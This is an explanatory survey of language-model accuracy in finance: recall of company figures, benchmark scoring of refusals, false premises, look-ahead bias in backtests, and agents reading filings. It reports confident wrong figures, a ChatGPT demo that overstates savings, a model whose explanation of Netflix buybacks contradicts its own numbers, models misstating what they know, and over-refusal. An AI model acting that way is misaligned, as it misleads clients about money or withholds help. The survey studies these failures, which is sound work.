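# Factual accuracy, domain grounding and personalization of language models in finance

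## Financial decisions that language models are asked to support

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. In finance, people use them to read company reports, to explain tax and pension rules, and increasingly to ask what to do with their own money. Three weaknesses limit how far people should rely on the answers. The models produce false figures and rules as fluently as true ones. They miss definitions, conventions and official sources that financial answers depend on. Their advice is also less tailored to the individual than its wording suggests.

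### Who asks, and for what

An analyst at an investment firm spends much of the week on annual reports, transcripts of calls with executives, regulatory notices and news. *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis* (Lopez-Lira, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the work on such text into classification (such as deciding whether an item is good or bad news for the company), extraction of names and figures, summarization, and question answering, which often requires combining a table with the surrounding text and then calculating. The models the survey covers are now out of date, and it describes an industry slow to adopt language models.

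In June 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, held a workshop on language models with two research bodies, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the Institut Louis Bachelier in Paris. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, the 2025 report on the workshop by Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, reports that 85% of the 32 respondents worked for organisations already using the models. They were experts attending an event on the subject, so the figure is a poor guide to the average firm. Asked for the most promising uses in financial decision-making, they named document summary and management most often, while tailored proposals for customers ranked last of the eight uses.

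Estimates of how many people ask AI about money range from about one adult in seven to more than half, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the pollsters asked. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports a 2026 Gallup survey in which three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and 18% of those seekers had used AI, or 13 to 14% of all adults. About a quarter of the younger seekers had used it, compared with 7% of baby boomers. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people, put current use for personal finance at 16% in April 2026. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that more than half of US and UK adults have asked AI for financial advice, with no time limit specified. A survey by the bank TD, covered in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*,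 asked about using AI "to make financial decisions" and found that 77% of Gen Z and 30% of boomers did so. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and plans.

Most of this use is still fairly cautious. Among British users of AI for personal finance, 72% had it summarise or explain something, 61% asked what they should do based on information they supplied, and 24% uploaded documents such as bank statements. Use was heaviest for high-stakes decisions. Nearly half of the small group shopping for debt advice used AI, as did about a third of those looking at pensions or investments. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% then compared the answer with other sources, and 14% to 25% followed the suggestion. JD Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn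 to AI* (2026) reports a much higher figure, finding that 73% of Canadians who use AI for financial advice act on it. Both results can be true, since a person can check an answer and then act on it, but the share who act without checking remains quite uncertain.

The case for using language models for financial guidance is largely about price. Lo and Ross (2024), in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, saw a chance to bring good financial planning to people who cannot afford it today. That group is large. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the FCA, reports that 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice. In the Gallup survey, 60% of guidance-seekers classed as financially fulfilled had worked with a professional adviser, compared with 14% of the financially stressed. AI use was slightly higher among the stressed, at 21% compared with 15%. *Some US adults are using AI for financial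 guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that cost often deters younger adults from hiring a professional.

Cheap advice helps only if it is decent, and there is some evidence that AI advice can be. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a working paper by economists including Taha Choukhmane of MIT, finds that such advice is broadly in line with what economic theory recommends over a lifetime, though uneven between groups of people. Choukhmane suggested to Morga that people use AI for explanations and definitions, for instance to learn how a mutual fund differs from an index fund, and combine these with other sources they trust.

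### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

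where each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. Training consists of adjusting billions of internal numbers, the parameters, so that the text in the training collection becomes more probable. Further training on examples of good answers turns a program that continues text into one that responds to questions.

This procedure does not look up figures. Suppose a company's revenue was $4.2 billion and the model assigns a probability of 70% to the continuation "4.2" and 20% to "4.1". Software that samples from those probabilities will print "4.1" in about one answer in five, in an otherwise identical sentence. For this reason, Nie, Kong and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* against relying on a single response. Always choosing the most probable token removes most of the variation but does not help when that token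 is wrong.

Lo and Ross asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to explain mean reversion (the tendency of prices to drift back towards their average) with references. It cited a real paper, "Mean Reversion in Stock Prices", but attributed it to Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch in 1991 instead of James Poterba and Lawrence Summers in 1987. Diebold and Rudebusch are real economists, so the citation looks plausible, and a reader without the paper to hand has no reason to doubt it.

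Retrieval and fine-tuning are two of the ways developers can change what goes into an answer. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input. The model's parameters stay the same, but if the passages contain the correct revenue figure, the model is far more likely to copy it than to invent another. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples, such as financial questions with approved answers. It can teach vocabulary, format and habits of analysis, but it is a poor way to keep up with share prices because every update requires more training. Participants at the ESMA workshop also found it hard to confine a fine-tuned model strictly to its field.

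A language model can also use tools. It writes a request, such as a sum for a calculator or a query for a search engine, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model that works through a task in a series of such steps is called an agent. Bagattini and colleagues describe the cycle as thought, action and observation, and they recommend telling the model precisely where to look. They also caution that retrieval and fine-tuning reduce false statements but do not necessarily eliminate them. A retrieved passage can come from the wrong year, and the model can give a calculator the wrong numbers.

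### One client, one question

For example, a hypothetical 34-year-old client employed in the United States has $60,000 in savings and $9,000 of credit-card debt at 22% interest, and asks whether to put $20,000 into one company's shares.

Part of the answer depends on how much the company earns, how much it owes, and what its shares cost today. Much of this information is in its filings, the reports a company must submit to a regulator, especially the annual Form 10-K.

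The client also needs to understand rules and conventions, such as how the United States taxes a gain on shares and whether the "earnings" in a headline follow accounting standards or the company's own adjusted definition. Even "2025 revenue" is ambiguous, because many companies' financial years do not end in December.

The rest of the relevant information concerns the client and does not appear in any filing. The card debt costs about $1,980 a year in interest if the balance stays the same, and $20,000 is a third of the client's savings. The decision also depends on when the client will need the money, how secure their job is, and whether they work for the company, in which case they could lose both wages and savings in one bad year.

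A statement is factual if it is true, and faithful if the document given to the model supports it. Nie and colleagues describe a stock-prediction system whose designers score it in much this way, by checking whether the facts in a response appear in, or follow from, the supplied material. A statement can easily be factual without being faithful, or the reverse. If the software supplies an old 10-K and the company has since corrected its revenue, an answer that repeats the old figure is faithful but false. If the model adds a true remark about a competitor that the filing never mentions, the remark is factual but unfaithful. Hallucination usually means a fluent statement that fails on either count, although Bagattini and colleagues use the word only for false or misleading information.

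Domain grounding means tying an answer to the sources, definitions, conventions and rules that govern a financial question. An answer is poorly grounded if it reports two companies' profits correctly but compares one's adjusted figure with the other's unadjusted figure. A recommendation is suitable if it fits the client's goals, finances and attitude to risk, and some version of this requirement is a legal duty for human advisers. An answer could describe a company without error and still make a recommendation that is unsuitable for someone paying 22% interest on credit card debt.

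An example in OpenAI's announcement of its personal finance feature shows that a more personalized answer can still be inaccurate. ChatGPT answers a request for help with saving a little more, first without access to the user's accounts and then with it. The first answer lists tips that would suit almost anyone. The second uses the person's salary and spending by category, but it overestimates the savings. The user had spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks between February 1 and May 9, or roughly $500 a month. ChatGPT proposes a monthly cap of $450 and estimates that this would save $150 to $250 a month, when it would save about $50. It also overestimates the savings on shopping and transport. It puts the total at about $705 a month, but based on the spending it lists, the plan would free roughly $240 to $345, which is not enough to cover the $500 monthly transfer it recommends. One demonstration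 cannot show how often such errors occur.

### Where the problems were named

Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and Ross, a graduate student there, published their research agenda in March 2024. They named three challenges for language models as financial advisers: domain expertise tailored to a user's situation, trustworthiness and ethics, and regulatory compliance. They also listed false statements as a general limitation of the models. A revised version, *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (2024), appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review that August and lists four challenges, because it separates tailoring from expertise. This separation is sensible, since a model can know finance well without knowing the circumstances of the person it is advising.

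In an example from Lo and Ross, GPT-4 answered "Should I invest in the stock market now?" with a disclaimer and seven general steps, including building an emergency fund, diversifying and consulting an adviser. Lo and Ross would have preferred a reply that began by asking the person for more information. Conference slides by Ross (2024) show an answer about planning for retirement at 24 that congratulates the user on starting early, then recommends tracking expenses and keeping three to six months' worth in reserve, which is advice a 50-year-old might also receive. Lo and Ross say that advice should change when a client's circumstances create different financial needs, but not merely because the client's gender identity is different.

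Lo and Ross support their agenda with a few transcripts but no measurements. Their proposed remedies, such as building analogues of empathy into the models and subjecting the models to a kind of natural selection, remain speculative. Their diagnosis has held up better, even though the models they tried are now very old. According to MIT Sloan, Lo has since become much more optimistic and now thinks ChatGPT can give reliable, individualized advice, though he still tells users to cross-check it and bear the responsibility themselves.

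Researchers closer to professional users raised different concerns. Nie and colleagues, surveying financial applications in June 2024, discussed hallucination, uncertain answers, cost and legal responsibility, but did not list personalizing advice among the challenges. At the ESMA workshop, the main worries were poor quality of service and legal or reputational harm, especially in dealings with the public. Participants observed that the models' confident tone makes false content harder to spot. They also weighed errors by their consequences, noting that a false statement from a customer-service chatbot may embarrass the firm, while one in a summary for an investment analyst may lose money. To catch errors, they compared the outputs of several models, spot-checked answers against the source text, or had one model check another's work. The industry had no common baseline for accuracy.

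## Testing what a model knows from memory

A firm that wants its own baseline for accuracy can first test the model alone, without documents or a search tool. Most finished products have both, but the model still relies on memory when a search finds nothing useful, and it needs some knowledge to search at all. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an acronym, which a model has to understand before it can search for the right thing.

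### Scoring answers and refusals

The tester starts with facts that have one published value. A company's revenue for a given year works well because it appears in the annual filing, whereas a ratio such as return on assets would test memory and arithmetic together. The tester also sets a tolerance, since answering $4.2 billion when the true figure is $4.23 billion is not a serious mistake. With a 10% tolerance, any answer from about $3.8 billion to $4.65 billion would pass.

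A test should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose two models each face 100 questions and remember 40 of the answers. The first guesses at the other 60 and gets 5 right, for a total of 45 correct and 55 wrong. The second guesses at only 5, gets them all wrong and declines the rest, for a total of 40 correct and 5 wrong. A score based only on correct answers would rank the first model higher, even though it gave 50 more wrong answers.

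| | Always guesses | Often declines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 40 |
| Wrong | 55 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 8% |
| Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | −10 | 35 |

The guesser wins on accuracy, though it has stated eleven times as many false figures. Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, therefore rank models by a net score:

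Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partly correct ones, and a the number of refusals. They also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which corresponds to the fifth row of the table.

The penalty for a wrong answer determines when guessing raises a model's expected score. With a penalty of one point, a guess that has probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is above one half. With a penalty of three points, q would have to exceed three quarters. A firm whose staff copy figures straight into recommendations might well prefer the stricter rule. Jackson and colleagues suggest a milder one, because under the present formula a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested.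 None of those models refused every question, although one declined 58% of them.

### What models remember about company revenue

In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested models' recall of 197,011 revenue figures for 17,621 companies listed in the United States between 1980 and 2022. For each figure, they asked one plain question giving the company's name and the financial year, because ordinary investors are unlikely to write elaborate prompts. Software extracted the number from the reply. They counted an error under 10% as a success and a larger one as a hallucination. Replies with no number were counted separately.

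Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the correct 2017 revenue for 54.17% of companies but the correct 1995 revenue for only 6.32%. The US regulator's online database has made the accounts of public companies freely available since 1995, so the gap is not due to older accounts being unpublished. The other three models that answered the full set, including GPT-4o, also did better on recent years, apart from a dip in 2021 and 2022 that Shah and colleagues could not explain. The trend persisted among 430 companies with accounts for every year, so it does not come from companies joining or leaving the stock market.

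A 10% tolerance is generous for a company whose sales change slowly. If revenue grows by 5% a year, last year's figure counts as correct for this year, so some of the successes may show only that the model has learned the company's approximate size. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis for GPT-4o at 5% and 20% and found the same patterns, but an outdated figure can sometimes pass at 5% too.

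Questions about larger companies drew more correct answers and also more hallucinations. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in market value (share price times number of shares) raised the log odds of a correct answer by 1.0091, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. It raised the log odds of a hallucination by 0.1914, multiplying those odds by about 1.2. Both can rise because the model gives a figure more often for larger companies. For example, it might give 5 right figures, 15 wrong ones and 80 replies without a number for 100 small companies, but 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 without a number for 100 large ones. Shah and colleagues suspect that the model is more confident about large companies, but they did not test the cause. Their explanation seems plausible, since there is enough text about a widely discussed company for the model to produce a number almost every time, though not always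 enough for it to match the right number to the right year.

Shah and colleagues calculate yearly hallucination rates by dividing the number of wrong figures a model gives by the number of questions it fails to answer correctly, not by the total number of questions. The rate can therefore rise even when the model gives fewer wrong figures. Suppose a model gets 6 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong for an early year, then 54 right and 30 wrong for a recent one. Its hallucination rate rises from 43% (40 of 94 failures) to 65% (30 of 46). The finding about company size is not affected, because that regression covers all the questions.

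A client who asks about a famous company will therefore usually get a figure, but getting one is weak evidence that it is right. Uneven recall may also affect recommendations. In a small follow-up on 2,751 companies, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o recall past revenues, forecast the next one, and then recommend buying or selling. A tenfold increase in market value raised the odds of "buy" by about 8%, a small effect measured for a single year.

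### Recall and refusal in newer models

The models in that study are now old, and recall has improved much since. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues asked models 6,000 difficult questions from business, law, health and other fields, and told them to admit ignorance rather than answer wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about half of all the questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but gave far fewer wrong answers and so had the highest net score, which was only 4.8.

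The best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is 54, even though the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon achieved that score with a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got roughly 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong. Per hundred questions, Fable would therefore give about nine more right answers than Carbon and seventeen more wrong ones. Carbon looks like the better choice for unaided recall of figures that nobody will check. A buyer in finance should still run a separate test, because different models led on business and on law in the 2025 edition.

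Declining to answer can reduce hallucination, but it also makes a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, two small models both scored 38.80% on knowledge, but one hallucinated on 30.00% of questions and the other on 58.67%, largely because the first declined more often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, which would frustrate most clients. *KGHaluBench* recommends refusals that tell the user where to find the answer. For a revenue question, the refusal could name the company's 10-K and the year to look up.

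A refusal also does not prove that the model lacks the fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called FinDendro from 2,226 dated US facts about economic statistics, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. The model first picks a value from a short list. In a separate question, it picks both a value and a statement that it knows the answer or is guessing. To limit lucky answers, Qian and colleagues excluded from the recall score the 47% of numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would succeed. Random choice would then score about 27%.

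GPT-5 scored 76%, but it chose an "I know" option for only 38% of the facts. It was right on 95% of the facts it marked as known and 61% of those it marked as unknown. The gap was widest for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but marked only 5% of the facts as known. Two small Qwen models overstated their knowledge, marking about 70% of the facts as known while scoring 36% and 37%. These scores are not comparable with those of Shah and colleagues, because picking from a list is easier than producing a number unaided. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides some evidence from inside the models. It reports that estimates drawn from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, were better than those in its written replies.

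### Questions that contain a falsehood

Clients sometimes ask questions that assume something false. The 34-year-old might write, "Since the company has no debt, is it safe to put in $20,000?" If the company does have debt, a useful answer has to correct that assumption before discussing the purchase.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model corrects false statements in a prompt. It has 50 basic and 50 advanced finance questions, as well as sets for health and law. Each prompt opens with a false statement introduced by "As we know" and then asks a question. A reply counts as correct if a reader would realise that the statement was false. A second model, GPT-5-mini, marked the replies, and its marks matched those of human reviewers on 90% to 95% of a sample.

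GPT-5 pointed out the falsehood in 96% of the basic finance questions and 82% of the advanced ones. The average across six models fell from 91.7% on the basic questions to 71.7% on the advanced ones, and OpenAI's smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 96% to 54%. These scores count blank or garbled replies as failures. When Szelestey and colleagues removed the affected questions for every model, Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 76% to 90.9% on the advanced set and overtook GPT-5, which scored 84.8%. There are too few questions to rank the leading models reliably.

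The individual items suggest that the result may also depend on how the false claim relates to the question. All six models corrected the claim that cash is the least liquid asset, in a question about why advisers recommend holding an emergency fund in cash. A sensible answer to that question almost automatically contradicts the claim. All six failed when a false remark about the cash-to-revenue ratio preceded a question about what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A model can answer that question well without addressing the remark. The test counts this as a failure, which is defensible because the client keeps the false belief, but it is less serious than basing a recommendation on that belief. In longer answers from one model, Qwen3-30B, the false premise hardly changed the number of correct finance facts, which averaged 7.23 with it and 7.25 without.

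A question can also presuppose something that does not exist, such as an invented financial product. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on made-up terms and entities. Its six main models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The models that most reliably declined questions about made-up concepts also tended to decline questions about real ones. A tester should therefore mix real and invented items and ask both questions about each.

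### Forecasts that come from memory

A model's memory of past events can be a problem when testing trading strategies. Analysts judge a strategy with a backtest, which applies it to past data to calculate what it would have earned. If the strategy uses a model whose training text covers the same period, the model may reproduce what happened instead of predicting it. This is called look-ahead bias. Our client could encounter it in an advertisement claiming that an app's model would have beaten the market since 2015.

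On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A backtest that supplied the original headline and got a positive answer would have counted this memory as a successful forecast.

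Models recall economic statistics even more easily than old company accounts. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 to September 2023, just before the end of its training data, and found an average error of 0.03 percentage points. For later months the error was 0.26 points. Models also recall how well-known shares performed. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), they correctly answered 85.37% of questions about past prices and 92.94% of questions about how shares had reacted to particular events.

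Gao and colleagues turned their date-only question into a test for contaminated forecasts. They add the probabilities of "up" and "down", leaving out "unknown", to get a recall score L between 0 and 1. Then they fit an equation of this form to past returns:

return = a + b × F + c × L + d × (F × L) + error

F is the model's forecast from the news headline. If d is positive, the forecast works better on dates the model appears to remember, which suggests memory rather than analysis. In the study's data, a forecast one step more positive went with a next-day return 0.21% higher, and a one standard deviation rise in L increased that effect by about a third. The pattern disappeared in 2024, after the model's training data ended.

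This test is easy to run, but it relies on the model answering "unknown" when it does not remember, and FinDendro gives reason to doubt that models do this reliably. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy there fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but it continued to claim knowledge of dates up to early 2023, so L may flag dates the model has forgotten. A model like GPT-5 is a greater concern because it often denies knowledge of facts it can pick out correctly, so a low L would not show that it has no memory of them.

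Estimates of how much memory inflates a backtest vary with the model and the method. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) dampened remembered outcomes in five small models by altering how they chose words, then tested the models on five very large companies. Average backtest returns fell by 67.1% for the most affected model. For the three larger models, returns in 2025, outside the training period, changed little, which suggests that the method mostly removed memory and left analytical skill intact. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a separate evaluation, FINSABER, in which much of the models' advantage over the market disappeared after controls for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias (testing only companies that are still in business).

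### Keeping later knowledge out of a backtest

Telling a model to ignore later events is the easiest remedy, but it does not stop the model from using what it has memorized about them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 when judging whether US growth would exceed 2.5%. Its accuracy was 97.6% for periods before 2010 and 98.0% for later periods covered by its training data, but 40% for periods after that data ended. Qian and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to pretend it was an earlier date cut its statements of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

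Hiding names and dates does not reliably prevent recall either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company, figures, places and dates from an earnings call, and GPT-4o still identified it as the furniture company Ethan Allen's call for the first quarter of 2018. Even a failure to identify the call would be weak evidence that the model did not remember it, since a different clue might prompt recall. They argue that an analyst cannot measure a model's forecasting skill on any period covered by its training data, because a correct answer could come from skill or recall, and a wrong one could come from the model imitating the beliefs of the time. Using a model to extract a reported number from an old document is usually safe, but using it to judge whether a 2007 article about housing was optimistic is not, because its training data also covers what happened in 2008.

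Models trained only on text up to a given date, often called point-in-time models, are meant to have no knowledge of later events. A developer might train a model on documents written by the end of 2014 and test it on 2015, then train another version with one more year of text to test on 2016. The method depends on reliable dates, because a web page first published in 2014 and revised in 2019 could add later information to the training text. It is also expensive, which has kept these models small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them and found accuracy between 25% and 30%, or roughly chance, both before and after the training date. Because the models did not recall even the earlier events, their failure on later ones does not confirm that the date limit held. Larger models are on the way, and Gao and colleagues mention one with 4 billion parameters, about three times the size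 of the largest that Qian and colleagues tested.

Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, point out that even with a strict date limit on its training text, a model gives a backtest a subtler advantage because it relies on later technology. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the computing equipment for the largest models came later still. An investor in 2015 could not have used a modern model, even one trained only on text from 2015, so a backtest may show profits that nobody could have made.

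Testing only on events after the training data ends avoids remembered outcomes, but the available period is often short. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) adds that a fall in performance after that date does not by itself prove earlier memorization, since market conditions may also have changed. Koijen and Levy instead record predictions before the outcome exists. They give models the content of companies' earnings announcements as they appear and ask how the share price will react. With more than 2,000 announcements a quarter, evidence builds up quickly. Combined with a standard measure of how far earnings beat expectations, the models' predictions explained 11% to 16% of the variation in returns. Refining the instructions raised this figure, but it stayed below 20%. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) similarly collects estimates of economic indicators before their official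 release. However, a live test cannot show how a model would have handled the 2008 crash.

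## Answering questions from company filings

A model that can open a company's filings doesn't need to remember the figures in them, but it still has to find the right ones, read them correctly and calculate with them. The client might ask whether the company's profits are growing and whether it could struggle to repay its debts. To answer, an analyst, or an agent with a search tool and a calculator, would identify the company and the period, find the filing, extract the figures, choose a definition for each measure, do the calculation and cite the source.

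### Finding and reading the figures

A parent company and its listed subsidiary can have similar names but separate accounts, so a stock ticker or the regulator's company number is a safer identifier than a name. Confusion over the period causes far more errors. "Last year" could mean the last calendar year, the last financial year the company has reported on, or the latest four quarters. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents on 500 questions, each answered by one published figure. The best agent got 90.8% right. Of its errors, 63% came from confusing periods and 20% from picking the wrong data series. Claude scored 5.6 points higher on US companies than on foreign ones, but among companies whose financial year ends in December, it scored higher on the foreign ones. Kim and Huang attribute the overall gap to differences in how companies name their financial years.

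People also confuse reporting periods. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) includes a sample question about Salesforce's revenue for the quarter ended December 31, 2024. Salesforce's financial year ends on January 31, so none of its quarters ends on December 31. A careful agent would point this out and say which quarter it was using instead, rather than pick the nearest one without mentioning it.

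The agent must next choose which filing to use. The annual 10-K has audited accounts, while the quarterly 10-Q does not. A press release usually comes out sooner than either, but it often leads with the company's own adjusted figures. A later filing can also revise an earlier one. If a company sells a division, its next 10-K may remove that division's sales from previous years as well. An agent that takes 2024 revenue from the old 10-K and 2025 revenue from the new one would report a fall that is due only to the sale. It is safer to take both years from the newer filing.

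Some agents skip the filings and query a database of figures that analysts have already extracted. Kim and Huang found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.8% with a database and 19.8% with web search alone. Much of that gap was specific to Claude, which gave up on 55% of the questions and whose search tool returned only snippets of pages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 70% with web search alone. Kim and Huang both work for Daloopa, which owns the database, and the answer key came from the same records, so the test could hardly penalise errors in the data. A good database probably does help, but by less than Claude's scores suggest.

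An agent that reads the filing itself has to extract numbers from tables, footnotes and prose. A table usually states its units once, in the heading, so "4,230" under "in millions" means $4.23 billion. Parentheses mark negative numbers, and a 10-Q often prints three-month results next to nine-month results. The due date of a large loan, which matters to a client worried about debt, may appear only in a footnote.

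*Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on US filings. They answered 79.2% of questions correctly when the figure was in the current period of a main financial statement. Accuracy fell to 46.0% for figures about one business segment and 41.4% for numbers in prose. The models gave 944 confident wrong answers, of which 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line, and only 13% were for the wrong item. The leading models are much stronger, so these rates do not apply to them, but the mix of errors is a useful guide to what a reviewer should check first. A program that only confirms that a quotation appears in the filing will miss errors of scale and period, because the quoted digits are in the filing.

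### Choosing the definition

An agent can copy every figure correctly and still give the wrong answer if it combines them using the wrong definition. "Debt" sometimes includes leases, for example, and "earnings" are sometimes adjusted. *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a benchmark from Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, includes an example where the result depends on which denominator is used.

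The question concerns Centene, a US health insurer. It asks whether Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, which year came closer if it did not, and what its medical loss ratio was in each year. This ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care. US rules set a floor of 85% for large employers' plans and 80% for individuals and small employers, and an insurer that falls below the floor owes a rebate. Centene calls its version the health benefits ratio:

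Medical loss ratio = medical costs / premium revenue

For 2020 this is $86,264 million / $100,055 million, or 86.22%. For 2025 it is $157,702 million / $171,556 million, or 91.92%. On these figures, the company as a whole was above the 85% floor in both years and closer to it in 2020.

Centene also earns money from services, and an agent could easily divide by premium and service revenue together.

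| Denominator for 2020 | Amount | Ratio | Compared with the 85% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium revenue | $100,055 million | 86.22% | 1.22 points above |
| Premium and service revenue | about $103,800 million | 83.11% | 1.89 points below |

A denominator about 4% larger reverses the conclusion. The agent can't tell from the arithmetic which denominator is correct, so it has to know that the rule is about premiums.

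The benchmark's answer is also open to question. In a response published by Vals AI, a model calculated both ratios correctly but noted that insurers owe rebates by plan and by state, so Centene could owe some even when its company-wide ratio was high. The model found $294 million payable under the minimum-ratio rule on the 2025 balance sheet and $238 million on the 2020 one. It also cited a news report that a Centene subsidiary had to pay Missouri policyholders $87.5 million in rebates in September 2025. The response scored 60 out of 100 because it did not state that Centene owed no rebate in either year. For someone who wants to know whether policyholders received money, the model's answer seems more accurate than the answer key. An analyst who wants a quick comparison with a single floor might prefer the answer key, but the question did not call for that comparison.

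### Calculating and citing

A calculator or spreadsheet should do the arithmetic, using unrounded inputs. Rounding Centene's 2020 ratio to 86% before subtracting the floor gives a margin of 1 percentage point instead of 1.22, almost a fifth too low. A calculator does not help if the model gives it the wrong formula. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on US filings, classifies wrong formulas separately from errors of rounding, unit and period.

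A question about Netflix in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), an earlier version of the same benchmark, shows both a sound calculation and the limits of a citation. It asks for the percentage change in the number of its own shares that Netflix bought back between the fourth quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2024. The finance expert who wrote the reference answer found the two 10-Ks, located the table of share purchases in each, added up October to December and calculated the change. The model did the same:

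(1,165,827 − 5,477,608) / 5,477,608 = −78.72%

Dividing by the newer figure instead would have produced a fall of 370%, which is impossible. A simple plausibility check would catch that mistake, but not the wrong denominator in the Centene example.

The model cited both filings and the table it had used, but it also attributed the decline in shares repurchased mainly to higher share prices. The monthly prices in its answer do not support this. Multiplying them by the number of shares shows that Netflix spent about $2.5 billion on buybacks in the last quarter of 2023 and $0.9 billion a year later. Even at the 2023 prices, $0.9 billion would have bought 64% fewer shares. The reference answer contains only the figures, so the response still counted as correct. A client could reasonably assume that the two official filings listed at the end supported the explanation too.

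As agents get better at finding the right passage, calculation and rounding errors should make up a larger share of the errors that remain. *FinSAgent* (2026) reports this pattern in a system of several cooperating agents. Numerical precision accounted for 15% of the system's errors on one set of questions, and for none of the errors in the simpler systems it was compared with. However, the system made only about 26 errors on that set, so the finding is based on roughly four answers.

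### How errors accumulate

If an answer takes n steps, each with probability p of being right, and the errors are independent, the probability that every step is right is pⁿ. For twelve steps at 98% each:

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

More than a fifth of the twelve-step answers would contain an error, even though each step looks almost perfectly reliable. At 95% accuracy per step, only 54% of answers would be free of errors. Getting 95% of answers right would require about 99.6% accuracy per step. Real errors are not independent. An agent may notice an absurd result and go back, which makes a correct answer more likely, or it may misread the reporting period at the start and carry the mistake through every later step.

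Financial models in spreadsheets involve much longer chains of steps. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), agents receive a business scenario and source files and must build a complete workbook that would take an expert at least five hours. The tasks include discounted cash flow models, which value a company by estimating its future cash and converting it to its value today; leveraged buyout models, which calculate whether an investor could profit from buying a company mostly with borrowed money; and data-room summaries, which condense the records a seller shows to potential buyers.

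Claude Fable 5.1 led in October 2026 with 76.67%, and each task cost $15.93 and took about half an hour. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, a finance-trained model, scored 36.83%. Fable scored 87% on data-room summaries but 70% on both buyout and cash flow models. Nearly all the language models show this difference, which Vals AI attributes to early errors spreading through linked calculations. An error in a data-room summary tends not to affect the rest of the summary.

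The scores for different kinds of check support this explanation. When Fable built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of them contains a wrong value. Suppose a workbook correctly multiplies last year's revenue by a growth rate, but the agent took the revenue from the wrong column. A reviewer who inspects only the formulas would approve the workbook, even though the forecast is wrong and so is every profit and valuation that depends on it.

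### From FinanceBench to Finance Agent

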